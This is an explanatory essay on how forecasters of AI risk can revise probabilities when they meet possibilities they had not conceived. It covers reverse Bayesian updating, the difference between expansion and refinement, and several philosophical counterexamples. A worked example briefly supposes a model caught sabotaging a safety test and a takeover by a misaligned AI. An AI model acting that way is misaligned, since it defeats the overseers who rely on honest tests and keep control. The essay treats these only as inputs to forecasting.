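# How forecasters of AI risk should reason about hypotheses they have not yet conceived

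## What it means not to have thought of a possibility

Economists and philosophers use "unawareness" to mean not having conceived of a possibility. It differs from ordinary uncertainty, in which a person has a possibility in mind but does not know whether it is true. People who forecast the effects of advanced artificial intelligence typically list a few scenarios, give each a probability, and add up the probabilities of the bad ones to estimate the overall risk. The list can include only scenarios somebody has thought of, and researchers have kept adding to it.

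Most of the theory comes from economics and philosophy of science. Economists began studying unawareness because people sign contracts that fail to mention something that later happens. Philosophers of science faced the same problem when they asked how to weigh existing theories, given that someone may later invent a better one. They have developed a rule for revising probabilities when someone thinks of a new possibility, a way to reserve some probability in advance for possibilities no one has thought of, and ways to plan for such possibilities without assigning them precise probabilities.

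### Credences, and what evidence can do to them

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. An imaginary forecaster recognises three ways the arrival of advanced AI could turn out. Her credence is 0.80 in a good outcome, 0.12 in a takeover by a single misaligned system (an AI whose goals conflict with what people want from it), and 0.08 in catastrophic misuse of AI by humans. Her total risk, or overall probability of catastrophe, is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20.

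The three outcomes form her state space, the set of mutually exclusive possibilities over which she spreads her probability. She assumes that exactly one of them will come true, so her credences must add up to 1. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, states the usual requirement that a person with credences in A and in B also has credences in "A or B", "A and B" and "not A". This forecaster therefore has a credence in "catastrophe", which for her means "takeover or misuse". She can assign probabilities only to the three outcomes and combinations of them.

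When she learns that something is true, the standard rule for revising her credences is conditioning. Her new credence in a hypothesis H, after learning evidence E, is her old credence in H given E:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is greater than 0.

In effect, she removes the possibilities that the evidence excludes and scales up her credences in the rest until they add up to 1. Suppose she learns for certain that no single system will ever take over. She drops the 0.12 and divides the other two credences by 0.88, which gives about 0.91 for a good outcome and 0.09 for misuse.

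The forecaster updates on weaker evidence in the same way. Suppose an AI company catches one of its models sabotaging a safety test, and she had put the chance of such an incident at 0.6 if the world was heading for a takeover and at 0.2 otherwise. The joint probabilities of the incident with a good outcome, takeover and misuse are 0.16, 0.072 and 0.016. Dividing each by their sum, 0.248, gives updated probabilities of 0.65, 0.29 and 0.06, so her total risk rises from 0.20 to 0.35.

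Updating this way can never raise a credence of zero. The probability of "H and E" cannot exceed the probability of H, so if H starts at 0, the top of the fraction is 0 whatever the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* notes that when a hypothesis predicted very surprising evidence, its credence rises a great deal "unless it is zero to begin with".

A possibility missing from the state space cannot gain probability either, because there is no numerator to calculate for it. Conditioning only redistributes probability among the listed possibilities. If the forecaster observes something that had a one-in-a-thousand chance under each of her three outcomes, she divides 0.0008, 0.00012 and 0.00008 by their sum, 0.001, and gets back her original credences of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08. She gets the same result even if a fourth scenario, which she has not thought of,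 would have made the observation almost certain.

### Unaware, uncertain, or certain that it is false

Not having thought of a possibility is different from giving it probability zero, although in neither case can evidence increase a person's confidence in the possibility. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) illustrates the difference with the question "have you considered...?" The question changes the beliefs of someone who had never thought of the possibility, even though it gives her no evidence, but someone who was already certain that the possibility is false has no reason to change her mind.

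In one model, a buyer hires a contractor without having imagined all the costs the contractor might face. The contractor can tell her about costs she has missed before she draws up the contract. If she has overlooked only high costs, contractors with those costs will speak up, since otherwise she would offer them nothing worth accepting. If she has overlooked only low costs, no contractor will mention them, so she never learns of them. The possibilities a person is aware of therefore depend partly on whether others gain by telling her about them.

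*Unawareness* (Schipper 2014) adds a third category to the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and ambiguity. Under risk, a person conceives of all the relevant possibilities and can assign them probabilities. Under ambiguity, she conceives of them all but has trouble assigning the probabilities. Under unawareness, she does not conceive of them all. Schipper describes this as a lack of conception, as opposed to a lack of information. A forecaster who cannot decide whether the probability of misuse is 0.05 or 0.15 faces ambiguity. More data on misuse might help her decide, but it would not help with a scenario she has not conceived.

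Authors differ on how much counts as unawareness. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* defines it broadly. A person is aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this definition, early industrialists were unaware of global warming because they had no notion of a greenhouse effect on a global scale. The definition also covers a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth that eats prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She asks whether the moth will eat the cactus but forgets to ask whether it might become a pest itself. She knows what a pest is, but this possibility did not occur to her.

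Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that failing to attend to something is a different state from lacking the concepts to think of it. Their example of inattention is the Scotland Yard inspector in a Sherlock Holmes story who overlooks the dog's silence during the night but understands at once when Holmes mentions it.

A forecaster gives no probability to a scenario she forgot or to one she could not have imagined, so the distinction does not change her calculation. It does change what she can do about the omission, because a colleague or a checklist may remind her of a scenario she forgot, but a checklist cannot include an idea that nobody has had.

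### Knowing that something is missing

People can suspect that their list of possibilities is incomplete. In an example from *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998), someone having a house built fails to foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway where she wants it. She may well know she has overlooked something, but she cannot know that she has overlooked the driveway regulations in particular, because she would have to be thinking of them to know that. *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness* (Schipper, 2022) extends the formal models to express such general suspicions, for instance that there might be something I am unaware of, or that someone else is aware of something I am not.

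*Unintended Consequences* (2026) contrasts two kinds of learner. The first abandons her view of the world when observations contradict it, but never considers that her current view might be incomplete, however many earlier ones she has abandoned. The second accepts that her view may be incomplete, though she cannot predict what observation would overturn it. She can still guess how valuable it would be to learn something unforeseeable, but that guess influences her choices only when she expects little from the options she already understands.

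The forecaster's credences of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08 add up to 1, and she has so far left no probability for scenarios outside her list. In this she is like the learner who never doubts her current view. If she suspected that her list was incomplete, she could reserve some probability for "none of the above", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis.

Unawareness turned out to be hard to model formally. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved that in a standard state-space model, given a few conditions that any notion of unawareness should meet, a person who is unaware of anything knows nothing at all.

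Schipper gives a short version of the proof. Suppose that a shareholder is unaware of a possible lawsuit against her firm.

1. She must then also be unaware of her own unawareness of the lawsuit.
2. A person who is unaware of a fact does not know it, and does not know that she does not know it. So the shareholder does not know the following: "I do not know that I am unaware of the lawsuit."
3. Nobody can ever know that she is unaware of a specific thing. The sentence in quotation marks is therefore true in every state of the model.
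4. In a standard model people know whatever is true in every state, so she does know it. That contradicts step 2, and the only way out is that she was never unaware of the lawsuit.

Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to using the same states both as the analyst's description of how the world might be and as what is supposed to be the person's own description. If she has not thought of the lawsuit, her description should be less detailed than the analyst's. Later economists therefore built models with several state spaces, some more detailed than others, and placed each person's beliefs in the space that matches what she has thought of.

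Fritz and Lederman object that the proof needs its conditions to hold in every state, including states that are in the model only to represent what somebody has in mind. They construct a three-state model in which the conditions hold at the state that describes the real situation, and a person in that state can be unaware of something without contradiction. This is a good objection to the choice of formal tools, but it does not challenge the assumption that matters most to a forecaster. At the real state, nobody knows which particular possibility she is missing, so a forecaster cannot identify it by studying her own list.

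### Expansion and refinement

Sometimes the missing possibility does come to mind. This is called awareness growth, and Steele and Stefánsson use an example to show that it takes two forms. In their example, you are deciding whether to see tonight's international film. You know it will be in French or German and will be either a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities.

Suppose you assume that a film must be either a thriller or a comedy, and then it occurs to you that it might be a drama. This kind of awareness growth, which adds a possibility outside those you had listed, is called expansion.

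Suppose instead that you remember how poor your French and German are, and realise that the dialogue could be easy or hard to follow. Each possibility on the list then splits in two, so that "French thriller" becomes "French thriller, easy" and "French thriller, hard", but no new film is added. Awareness growth that splits a listed possibility into finer ones is called refinement.

| What you have thought of | The possibilities | Number |
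|---|---|---|
| Language and two genres | French thriller, French comedy, German thriller, German comedy | 4 |
| The same, plus drama (expansion) | The same four, with French drama and German drama | 6 |
| The same, plus language difficulty (refinement) | An easy and a hard version of each of the four | 8 |

Steele and Stefánsson turn this into a formal test by writing each possibility as a string of simple facts, such as "French and thriller". Pure refinement and pure expansion both increase the number of possibilities, but refinement makes at least some of the strings longer, while expansion leaves their length unchanged. A refinement may apply to only some possibilities (perhaps only French comes in easy and hard varieties), and someone may combine refinement with expansion by thinking of dramas and language difficulty at the same time.

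Conditioning covers neither form, because it is a rule for shifting probability within a state space, and in both cases the state space itself has changed.

A colleague describes a fourth scenario to the forecaster, one that researchers have since argued for in print. People hand over more and more of the economy, the government and the culture to AI systems because the systems do the work better. Humans eventually lose their influence over what happens to them, even though no system seizes power and no person misuses one. The forecaster had never thought of this scenario, but she finds it plausible and agrees that it would be a catastrophe. Should she change her total risk estimate of 0.20?

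Whether her total should change depends on what she meant by "catastrophe". If she meant any permanent loss of human control over the future, and had pictured takeover and misuse as the forms it would take, then her 0.20 already covered the gradual loss of influence. The colleague has only shown her a finer way to divide that probability, which is called refinement. Her total can stay at 0.20, with the new scenario's share coming out of the 0.12 and the 0.08.

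Or perhaps she meant only takeover and misuse, and by a good outcome she meant one in which people still run their own affairs. Then nothing on her list covered the new scenario, so this is a case of expansion, and her total risk may have to change. Her three credences already add up to 1, so any credence she gives to the gradual loss of influence must come from those three. If any of it comes from the 0.80 she gave to a good outcome, her total risk rises. One well-known proposal, reverse Bayesianism, is to keep the ratios between the old credences the same.

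An intermediate case arises if she used "good outcome" loosely, to mean any future without a takeover or catastrophic misuse. Her 0.80 would then have already included the gradual loss of influence. Formally this is refinement again, but her total risk rises when she counts that outcome as a catastrophe.

Her three numbers are the same in all of these cases, so we cannot tell from them which case she is in. Steele and Stefánsson make the same point in *Beyond Uncertainty* about the conservationist and her moth. The possibility that the moth might become a pest is a refinement if she had left the matter open, and an expansion if she had tacitly assumed that it would not. A forecaster who never wrote down what "catastrophe" included may be unable to say afterwards what she had assumed, and she will be somewhat tempted to pick the reading that lets her keep her published figure. The question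 of whether the old categories already covered the new scenario comes up again in choosing a rule for revising credences and in judging the AI risk arguments that actually appeared late.

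## Reverse Bayesian updating and the share given to a new possibility

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010) named the rule of keeping the old ratios and derived it from assumptions about how people choose. The *American Economic Review* published the final version in 2013.

Karni and Vierø's model starts with acts, the things a person could do, and consequences, what she thinks might follow. A state of the world specifies the consequence of every act, so formally it is a function from acts to consequences. Karni and Vierø build the list of states from the acts and consequences the person has thought of, whereas economists often take the list as given. Building it this way makes it possible to work out how the list changes when she thinks of a new act or consequence.

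*Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2020) applies the model to a safety regulator who oversees a company with two activities. Suppose the company drills for gas and ships it, and each activity either causes harm or does not. Two acts with two possible consequences each give four states, and in general m acts and n consequences give n^m states. If the regulator puts the chance of harm at 0.3 for drilling and 0.2 for shipping, and treats the two as independent, her probabilities for the four states are as follows.

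| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling | no harm | no harm | harm | harm |
| Shipping | no harm | harm | no harm | harm |
| Probability | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

### Three kinds of discovery

The regulator might discover a new consequence. Karni and Vierø's historical example is syphilis, which Europeans before Columbus's voyages did not know could result from sex. Suppose the regulator learns that drilling and shipping can each cause a disaster far worse than the harm she had in mind. Two acts with three possible consequences each give nine states. This change is called expansion because it leaves her four old states unchanged and adds five new ones, in each of which at least one activity ends in disaster.

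She might instead discover a new act, as people did when somebody invented sound recording. If the company starts storing gas underground, and storage too can be harmful or harmless, there are three acts with two possible consequences each, which makes eight states. This is refinement, because each old state has split in two depending on whether storage would be harmful or harmless.

The last kind of discovery is a new link between an act and a consequence that the regulator already knew. Suppose she had believed that drilling could never cause harm, so she gave states 3 and 4 probability zero even though she could describe them. Then a drilling site poisons a well, and she has to treat both states as possible. She can describe the same states as before but now considers more of them possible. Conditioning cannot raise a probability from zero, and Karni and Vierø call the Bayesian approach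 "useless for this purpose".

Their example of a new link is yellow fever in Panama, where French doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread the disease. In the model, the doctors could describe a state in which the bowls caused the fever, because they knew about both, but they gave it probability zero. This description is slightly odd because, as Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, a person who gives an event probability zero would happily bet everything she owns against it. A doctor who had never connected the bowls with the fever need not have been willing to do so. Karni and Vierø count only new acts and new consequences as a genuine expansion of a person's universe.

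### The ratio rule

Write p for the person's probabilities before the discovery and p̂ for her probabilities afterwards. When she discovers a new consequence or a new link, the rule for any two states s and t that she already considered possible is

p(s) / p(t) = p̂(s) / p̂(t).

If s was three times as likely as t before, it is three times as likely now. The only way to keep every such ratio is to multiply all the old probabilities by the same number. Let δ be the total probability she gives to the new states. The old states then have 1 − δ to share between them, and since their probabilities used to add up to 1, the common multiplier must be 1 − δ:

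p̂(s) = (1 − δ) p(s).

Dividing both sides by 1 − δ gives p(s) = p̂(s) / (1 − δ), which is the formula for conditioning the new probabilities on the old state space. So if she later learned that none of the new states was true, ordinary conditioning would return her to her original probabilities. Conditioning removes states and scales up the probabilities of those that remain. Reverse Bayesian updating gets its name from doing the opposite.

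The forecaster's list fits this model if we treat "AI development goes ahead" as the only act. Her three outcomes are then both the consequences and the states. Her colleague's scenario, in which humans gradually lose their influence, adds a fourth consequence and so a fourth state. Suppose she gives it δ = 0.10. She multiplies each old credence by 0.90, so 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08 become 0.72, 0.108 and 0.072. Takeover is still one and a half times as likely as misuse. Her total risk rises from 0.20 to 0.108 + 0.072 + 0.10 = 0.28.

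Her total rises by only 0.08, because 0.02 of the new scenario's 0.10 comes from the two catastrophes already on her list. In general, if her total risk was R, adding a catastrophe with probability δ changes it to R + δ(1 − R). Under the rule, a forecaster's total therefore rises whenever she adds a catastrophe by expansion and gives it any probability above zero. If the colleague had instead described a missing good outcome, and she had given it 0.10, her total risk would have fallen to 0.18.

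For a new act Karni and Vierø need a variant of the rule, because the old states no longer exist as single states. Let E(s) be the set of new states into which s has split. The variant is

p(s) / p(t) = p̂(E(s)) / p̂(E(t)).

Here the new states all come from splitting old ones, so the sets E(s) cover the whole new state space and their probabilities add up to 1. Each set must therefore have the same probability as the state it came from. When the regulator hears about storage, she divides the 0.56 she gave to state 1 between "storage harmless" and "storage harmful".

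The same arithmetic applies to the forecaster if her colleague's scenario is a refinement. Suppose she still gives it 0.10. If her probabilities for takeover and misuse already covered it, she might take 0.06 from takeover and 0.04 from misuse, and her total risk stays at 0.20. If her 0.80 for a good outcome already covered it, she takes the 0.10 from that, and her total risk rises to 0.30.

| | Good outcome | Takeover | Misuse | Gradual loss of influence | Total risk |
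|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | not on the list | 0.20 |
| Expansion | 0.72 | 0.108 | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Refinement of the two catastrophes | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Refinement of the good outcome | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

She obeys the ratio rule in all three cases, since it only requires her to keep the ratios between her original categories, whatever these included. She also gives the new scenario the same probability each time, so the rule alone does not determine which total is right.

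### The consistency axioms

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about preferences. They assume that at any given level of awareness a person maximises expected utility, which means she weights the value of each possible result by its probability and picks the option with the highest sum. They then add an axiom, awareness consistency, that connects her preferences before and after the discovery. If two options differ only in their results in the old states, and she preferred one of them before the discovery, she must still prefer it afterwards.

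A pair of bets shows how this keeps the ratios the same. Suppose the forecaster can bet on her outcomes, with winnings measured in units of value to her. A bet that pays 2 if there is a takeover is worth 0.12 × 2 = 0.24 to her, and a bet that pays 3 if there is catastrophic misuse is worth 0.08 × 3 = 0.24, so she is indifferent between them. Now she hears about the gradual loss of influence. Both bets pay nothing in that case, so by the axiom she must remain indifferent. Twice her new credence in takeover must then equal three times her new credence in misuse, so the ratio is still 3 to 2.

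Karni and Vierø compare the axiom to the economist Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two options should not depend on circumstances in which both have the same outcome. For new acts, they use a similar axiom about bets on the sets into which the old states have split. For new links, they restate awareness consistency with previously impossible states in place of new ones. They also assumed that a discovery does not change how people rank lotteries over familiar prizes. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020), which generalises the original model, drops this assumption because Dominiak and Tserenjigmid had shown that it follows from the other assumptions.

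The axiom is convincing as long as the discovery doesn't affect how likely the old possibilities are relative to each other. The forecaster can accept it if her colleague's scenario gives her no reason to rethink how likely takeover is relative to misuse. Philosophers have found cases where a discovery does give such a reason, and experimenters have tested whether people keep the ratios unchanged.

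A discovery can also rule out a possibility already on the list, which the original model did not allow when the discovery was a new consequence. Karni and colleagues give the example of an injured athlete deciding whether to take a painkiller. He is sure that without it he will be fit next year but not next month, and he thinks that with it he has an even chance of being fit next month. Then he learns that the drug is highly addictive. This removes the possibility of competing next month, because he would need rehabilitation if he took the drug, and adds the possibility that he may never compete again.

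Karni and colleagues weaken the axiom so that it covers only the states the athlete considers possible both before and after, and the ratio rule then holds among those. Only one of his old states remains possible, in which he is fit next year whether or not he takes the drug. With only one state left, there are no ratios to preserve, so the rule does not constrain his new probabilities. A forecaster would be in much the same position if a new argument convinced her that a new catastrophe was possible and that most of her old scenarios were not.

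### The share the rule leaves open

The forecaster chose the 0.10 in her calculation by her own judgment. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their model is "silent about the absolute levels of these probabilities". She could have chosen any δ from 0 up to, but not including, 1 without changing the ratios between her old credences. Her total risk would be 0.208 with δ = 0.01, 0.40 with δ = 0.25, and 0.60 with δ = 0.50.

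She could even hear about the scenario, understand it, and give it no probability at all. Francetich and Schipper rule this out in their model of the buyer and the contractor by adding a separate condition called wariness. It requires a buyer who learns of costs she had overlooked to give at least some of them a positive probability. They admit that this can conflict with ordinary updating, since the buyer may be able to work out that no contractor has the most extreme costs.

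Karni and Vierø deny that the missing number is a serious limitation. They argue that ordinary Bayesian theory has a similar gap, since it determines how a person updates her prior, the probabilities she started with, but not what that prior is. Savage inferred the prior from a person's choices between bets. Similarly, we could infer a person's new probabilities from her choices after she learns of the new possibility, then use the rule to work back to her old ones.

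This is a fair reply for a theory that aims to describe choices, but it helps less with deciding what to believe. A Bayesian picks a prior once and then updates it on evidence, whereas a reverse Bayesian has to pick a new δ every time her list grows. In AI forecasting, δ may matter more than everything the rule does determine. Suppose the forecaster thinks of five new catastrophes, one after another, all of them expansions, and gives each one 0.10 at first. Her credence in a good outcome falls to 0.80 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.47, and her total risk rises to 0.53, although she has never changed the relative probabilities of her original three outcomes. If she can foresee this, she has a reason to set some probability aside beforehand. Karni and Vierø later built a model with room for "none of the above".

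### Act independence

When a discovery adds several new states at once, the person must choose both δ and how to divide it among those states, and the ratio rule determines neither. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) addresses the division by adding the assumption of act independence. Under this assumption, what one act leads to is statistically independent of what the others lead to, so the probability of a state is the product of the probabilities of the outcome it specifies for each act.

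They prove a theorem for each kind of discovery. For a new link, every old state keeps a share 1 − δ of its probability, as the ratio rule already implied. The remaining δ is divided among the new states in proportion to the probabilities of the old states they resemble. Suppose again that the regulator had thought drilling perfectly safe, so that she considered only states 1 and 2 possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. She now learns that drilling causes harm with probability 0.3, so δ is 0.3. States 1 and 2 fall to 0.56 and 0.14. State 3, which matches state 1 on shipping, gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and state 4, which matches state 2, gets 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Her probability that shipping causes harm is still 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20, so she needs a stricter safety standard for drilling but not for shipping.

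For a new consequence, she needs the probability that it follows each act. If the disaster has a probability of 0.10 for drilling and 0.05 for shipping, the chance that neither activity ends in disaster is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. The old states keep that share, and δ is 0.145. Independence then determines how the 0.145 is divided among the five new states. For example, the state in which drilling ends in disaster and shipping causes no harm gets 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.076. For a new act, each old state splits in proportion to the new act's own probabilities.

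Chakravarty and colleagues do not expect the assumption to hold everywhere. They think fracking's contamination of groundwater could plausibly be independent of whether imported liquefied gas catches fire. But whether a person catches HIV from a shared needle is probably related to whether she would catch it from unprotected sex, since both depend on how common the virus is around her. Two AI companies that train their models by similar methods look more like the HIV example, because a flaw in the shared method could appear in both companies' models.

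If independence fails, the regulator needs to know how strongly the outcomes are correlated. For a new act with a probability δ of causing harm, the formula for the part of an old state s in which it does so becomes

δ p(s) + ρ √( δ(1 − δ) p(s)(1 − p(s)) ),

where ρ is the correlation between harm from the new act and the old state s. Suppose storage causes harm with probability 0.1. In state 4, which has probability 0.06, drilling and shipping both cause harm. Under independence the chance that all three activities cause harm is 0.006. With a correlation of 0.5 it is about 0.042, roughly seven times as high.

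Without independence or any information about the correlation, the regulator can only give a range. In the example of the new link, the ratio rule fixes the probability of state 2 at 0.14 but allows state 4 any probability between 0 and 0.3. The probability that shipping causes harm could then be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.44, although she has learned nothing directly about shipping. Chakravarty and colleagues observe that unawareness has in effect turned into ambiguity, since she can now list all the relevant possibilities but cannot give them exact probabilities.

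The forecaster does not need the assumption, because she added only one new state and has nothing to divide. The number she lacks is δ itself. All three theorems assume that people learn the probabilities of newly discovered results as they discover them. That makes some sense for a regulator who can study accident reports, but a colleague's description of how humans might gradually lose their influence does not include a frequency.

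### Whether anyone could observe the rule in use

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, a published comment on the original article, Chambers and Hayashi (2018) criticise the model for predicting very little about people's observable choices. They prove that when a person discovers a new consequence, the model permits arbitrary reversals in her preferences between the acts actually open to her, even if an observer knows exactly how she ranks the consequences.

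The regulator's case shows how that can happen. Suppose the company can carry out only one of its activities, and she favours shipping because it is less likely to cause harm. Then she learns about the disaster. If she thinks that only shipping could cause it, with probability 0.10, she may well switch to drilling. If she thinks that only drilling could cause it, she will stay with shipping. In both cases she scales all her old probabilities down by the same factor and ranks the disaster below ordinary harm. An observer therefore can't tell from her choice whether she follows the rule.

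Bets would reveal more. Karni and Vierø's axioms apply to what they call conceivable acts, which are in effect bets on what the feasible acts would lead to. Awareness consistency concerns two such bets that pay the same amount in all the new states. Researchers can offer these bets in a laboratory, but people have few occasions to make them elsewhere.

Schipper remarks that the criticism applies to the way Karni and Vierø construct their states, not to the ratio rule itself. This seems right. In their construction, a new consequence could follow from any act, so the prospects of every act become uncertain again. The forecaster starts from a plain list of scenarios and can apply the rule without that construction.

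Her readers can also check whether she has followed it, because she publishes her credences. If her new figures were 0.72 for a good outcome, 0.10 for takeover, 0.08 for misuse and 0.10 for the gradual loss of influence, they could see that the ratio of takeover to misuse had dropped from 3:2 to 5:4 and ask her why. If they knew only that she used to support faster AI development and now opposes it, they could not tell whether she had kept her old ratios.

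## When a new possibility should change the old ratios

A new possibility may itself give the forecaster a good reason to change her ratio of takeover to misuse from 3:2 to 5:4. When it does, the ratio rule gives the wrong result.

### New ideas that bear on old questions

Steele and Stefánsson give an everyday counterexample. You see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Then someone points out that they may have been planning a surprise birthday party for you, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship.

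Suppose you thought the probability of an affair was 0.8 and the probability of a friendship was 0.2. You now think there is an even chance that they were planning a party, and that if they were, the probability of an affair is only 0.1. Your credence in an affair becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, which leaves 0.55 for friendship. The ratio of affair to friendship has changed from 4:1 to 9:11, although you have learned nothing new about what happened that evening.

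This is a case of expansion, because the party was missing from your list of explanations. Another case is special relativity, which nineteenth-century physicists had not conceived of, although they could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. After Einstein proposed the theory and physicists came to accept it, their confidence that the measured speed is always the same rose relative to their confidence that it varies.

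To illustrate refinement, Steele and Stefánsson return to the moment when you realise that the film's dialogue could be easy or hard to follow. You expect easy dialogue because you think the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, and you associate easy dialogue with thrillers. If you had thought a thriller and a comedy equally likely, you should now lean towards a thriller. Suppose you put the chance of easy dialogue at 0.8, and the chance of a thriller at 0.7 if the dialogue is easy and 0.4 if it is hard. Your credence in a thriller then rises from 0.5 to 0.64.

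Their explanation is that a new idea can change how the old propositions bear on one another. When you condition on evidence, you become certain of it, and your credences given that evidence stay the same. When your awareness grows, there is no such clean line between what changes and what stays fixed. In their model, a proposition such as "thriller" corresponds to a set of possibilities. Once you start to think about language difficulty, every possibility in that set is new and more detailed, so you cannot assume that "thriller" still relates to "comedy" as it did before.

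Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker principle, which requires only that you keep your old credences on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. The surprise party example satisfies it, since you still give an affair 0.8 assuming there was no party. The film example violates it, because refinement adds nothing outside the old possibilities, so under the principle you would have to leave "thriller" at 0.5. They reject the principle for refinement and leave open whether it always holds for expansion.

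A defender of the ratio rule could reply that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once you have thought of the party, so the rule never applied to it. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, and it would leave the rule with very little content. A defender could also say that you were only correcting careless reasoning about the film, since you already knew what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you had most of what the inference required but lacked a necessary link, which the new idea supplied.

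The rule may be sound in the setting for which Karni and Vierø devised it. There it applies to complete states, and when a person discovers a new consequence, each new state excludes all the old ones. A forecaster's categories are much broader. "Takeover" covers many possible histories, and a new idea may make some of them more credible without affecting "misuse".

### The other tenant and the other coin

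The philosopher Richard Bradley endorses a more general version of the rule, which covers all the propositions a person has considered, whether or not they are mutually exclusive. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) shows that this version can make it impossible to take a new possibility seriously.

You are staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and assign a credence of 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to Bob. You therefore assign 0.5 to "the singer is a tenant", because Bob is the only tenant you have thought of. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. "Bob" and "a tenant" had equal credences, so the general rule requires them to remain equal. That leaves a credence of zero that the other tenant is singing.

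Limiting the rule to pairs that exclude each other does not help. The singer must be either the landlord or a tenant, so each keeps a probability of 0.5. The landlord and Bob must also stay equally likely, so Bob keeps 0.5 too, which again leaves no probability for the other tenant.

Steele and Stefánsson had proposed a different restriction, which Mahtani examines. The ratio of A to B has to stay the same only if the new possibility is evidentially irrelevant to A versus B. If N is the new possibility and P⁺ stands for credences after the growth in awareness, this means that either

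P⁺(A | N) = P⁺(B | N) = 0, or P⁺(A | N) / P⁺(B | N) = P(A) / P(B).

The ratio of A to B must stay the same if N rules out both, or if supposing N true leaves their ratio unchanged. If the other tenant is the singer, then neither the landlord nor Bob is, so those two must stay equally probable. The landlord and "a tenant" need not stay equal, because the other tenant is also a tenant. You could give 0.4 to the landlord, 0.4 to Bob and 0.2 to the other tenant, which seems right even though it raises "a tenant" to 0.6.

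Mahtani describes a second case with the same structure. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you give 0.5 to heads, 0.5 to tails and 0.5 to the lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Stonehenge rules out both heads and the lion, so the restricted rule requires those two to stay equal. Giving Stonehenge 0.2 would therefore lower each of them to 0.4 and raise tails to 0.6. But a new design on one side of a fair coin does not make that side more likely to land up, so Stonehenge's share should come entirely from the lion.

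| | Landlord, or heads | Bob, or lion | Other tenant, or Stonehenge | Ratio that stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer in the shower | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | landlord to Bob |
| Coin | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | heads to tails |

Since the starting credences match and the new possibilities relate to the old ones in the same way, Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction can give the right answer in both cases. Something besides the person's credences in the possibilities she had considered must explain why the right answers differ. Mahtani suggests that people have attitudes even towards possibilities they are not conscious of. If you heard the singer shout that he and Bob are both tenants, you would be mildly surprised in what looks like communal housing that you are visiting for the first time, but astonished in a small flat you know well. You had not thought of another tenant in either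 place, so your different reactions must reflect different prior attitudes.

This is plausible for possibilities that a person could easily have thought of. Mahtani does not extend it to radically new concepts, and a forecaster may have had no attitude towards a scenario she could not have imagined. A simpler difference between the two cases is what the original 0.5 rested on. You gave tails 0.5 because the coin was fair, regardless of what the tails side showed, whereas you gave "a tenant" 0.5 only because you had counted one tenant.

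### Repairs and weaker rules

One way to defend the ratio rule is to split awareness growth into two steps. A person first becomes aware of the new possibility while keeping her old ratios, and then revises them through ordinary learning. Steele and Stefánsson object that she learns nothing in the second step that could explain the change. Mahtani adds that if the new possibility starts with zero probability, conditioning can never raise it.

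Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process at a different point. In awareness revision, a person works out which propositions in her new view correspond to which propositions in her old one. In belief extension, she then assigns credences. Roussos reformulates the ratio rule to take the result of awareness revision as its input, which allows it to handle cases like Mahtani's. The model does not determine which propositions a person should match up. Roussos proposes that she do so conservatively, preserving whatever earlier reasoning the new idea has not disturbed, but works this out only for a special case.

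The forecaster faced the same task when deciding whether her old "good outcome" already included a gradual loss of influence. Roussos is right that she must settle this before any rule about ratios can help her. But even after settling it, she may still need to change her ratios, as the film example shows.

In *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) adapts six standard arguments for conditioning to cases where a person becomes aware of new possibilities. Three are based on the practical results of her choices and three on the accuracy of her credences. All six support conditioning when she learns new evidence, but they lead to different conclusions about what she should do when her awareness grows.

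Two of the arguments are based on the expected value of a person's plan for updating. She can calculate this for a plan that responds to evidence, because each possibility on her list specifies what she would learn if it were true. She can't calculate it for a plan that responds to awareness growth, because her list doesn't include what new possibilities she might think of. These arguments therefore place no constraint on her new credences, a result Pettigrew calls Anything Goes.

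Two other arguments support the Weak Reflection Principle, which requires your present credences to be a weighted average of the credences you might adopt under your plan for revising them. The principle permits very odd plans. Suppose your credence that your friend Jan is on the political left is 1/2. You plan to lower it to 5/12 if you think of a new distinction within the left, and to raise it to 7/12 if you think of one within the right. These average to 1/2, so your plan satisfies the principle, even though you have no reason for either change.

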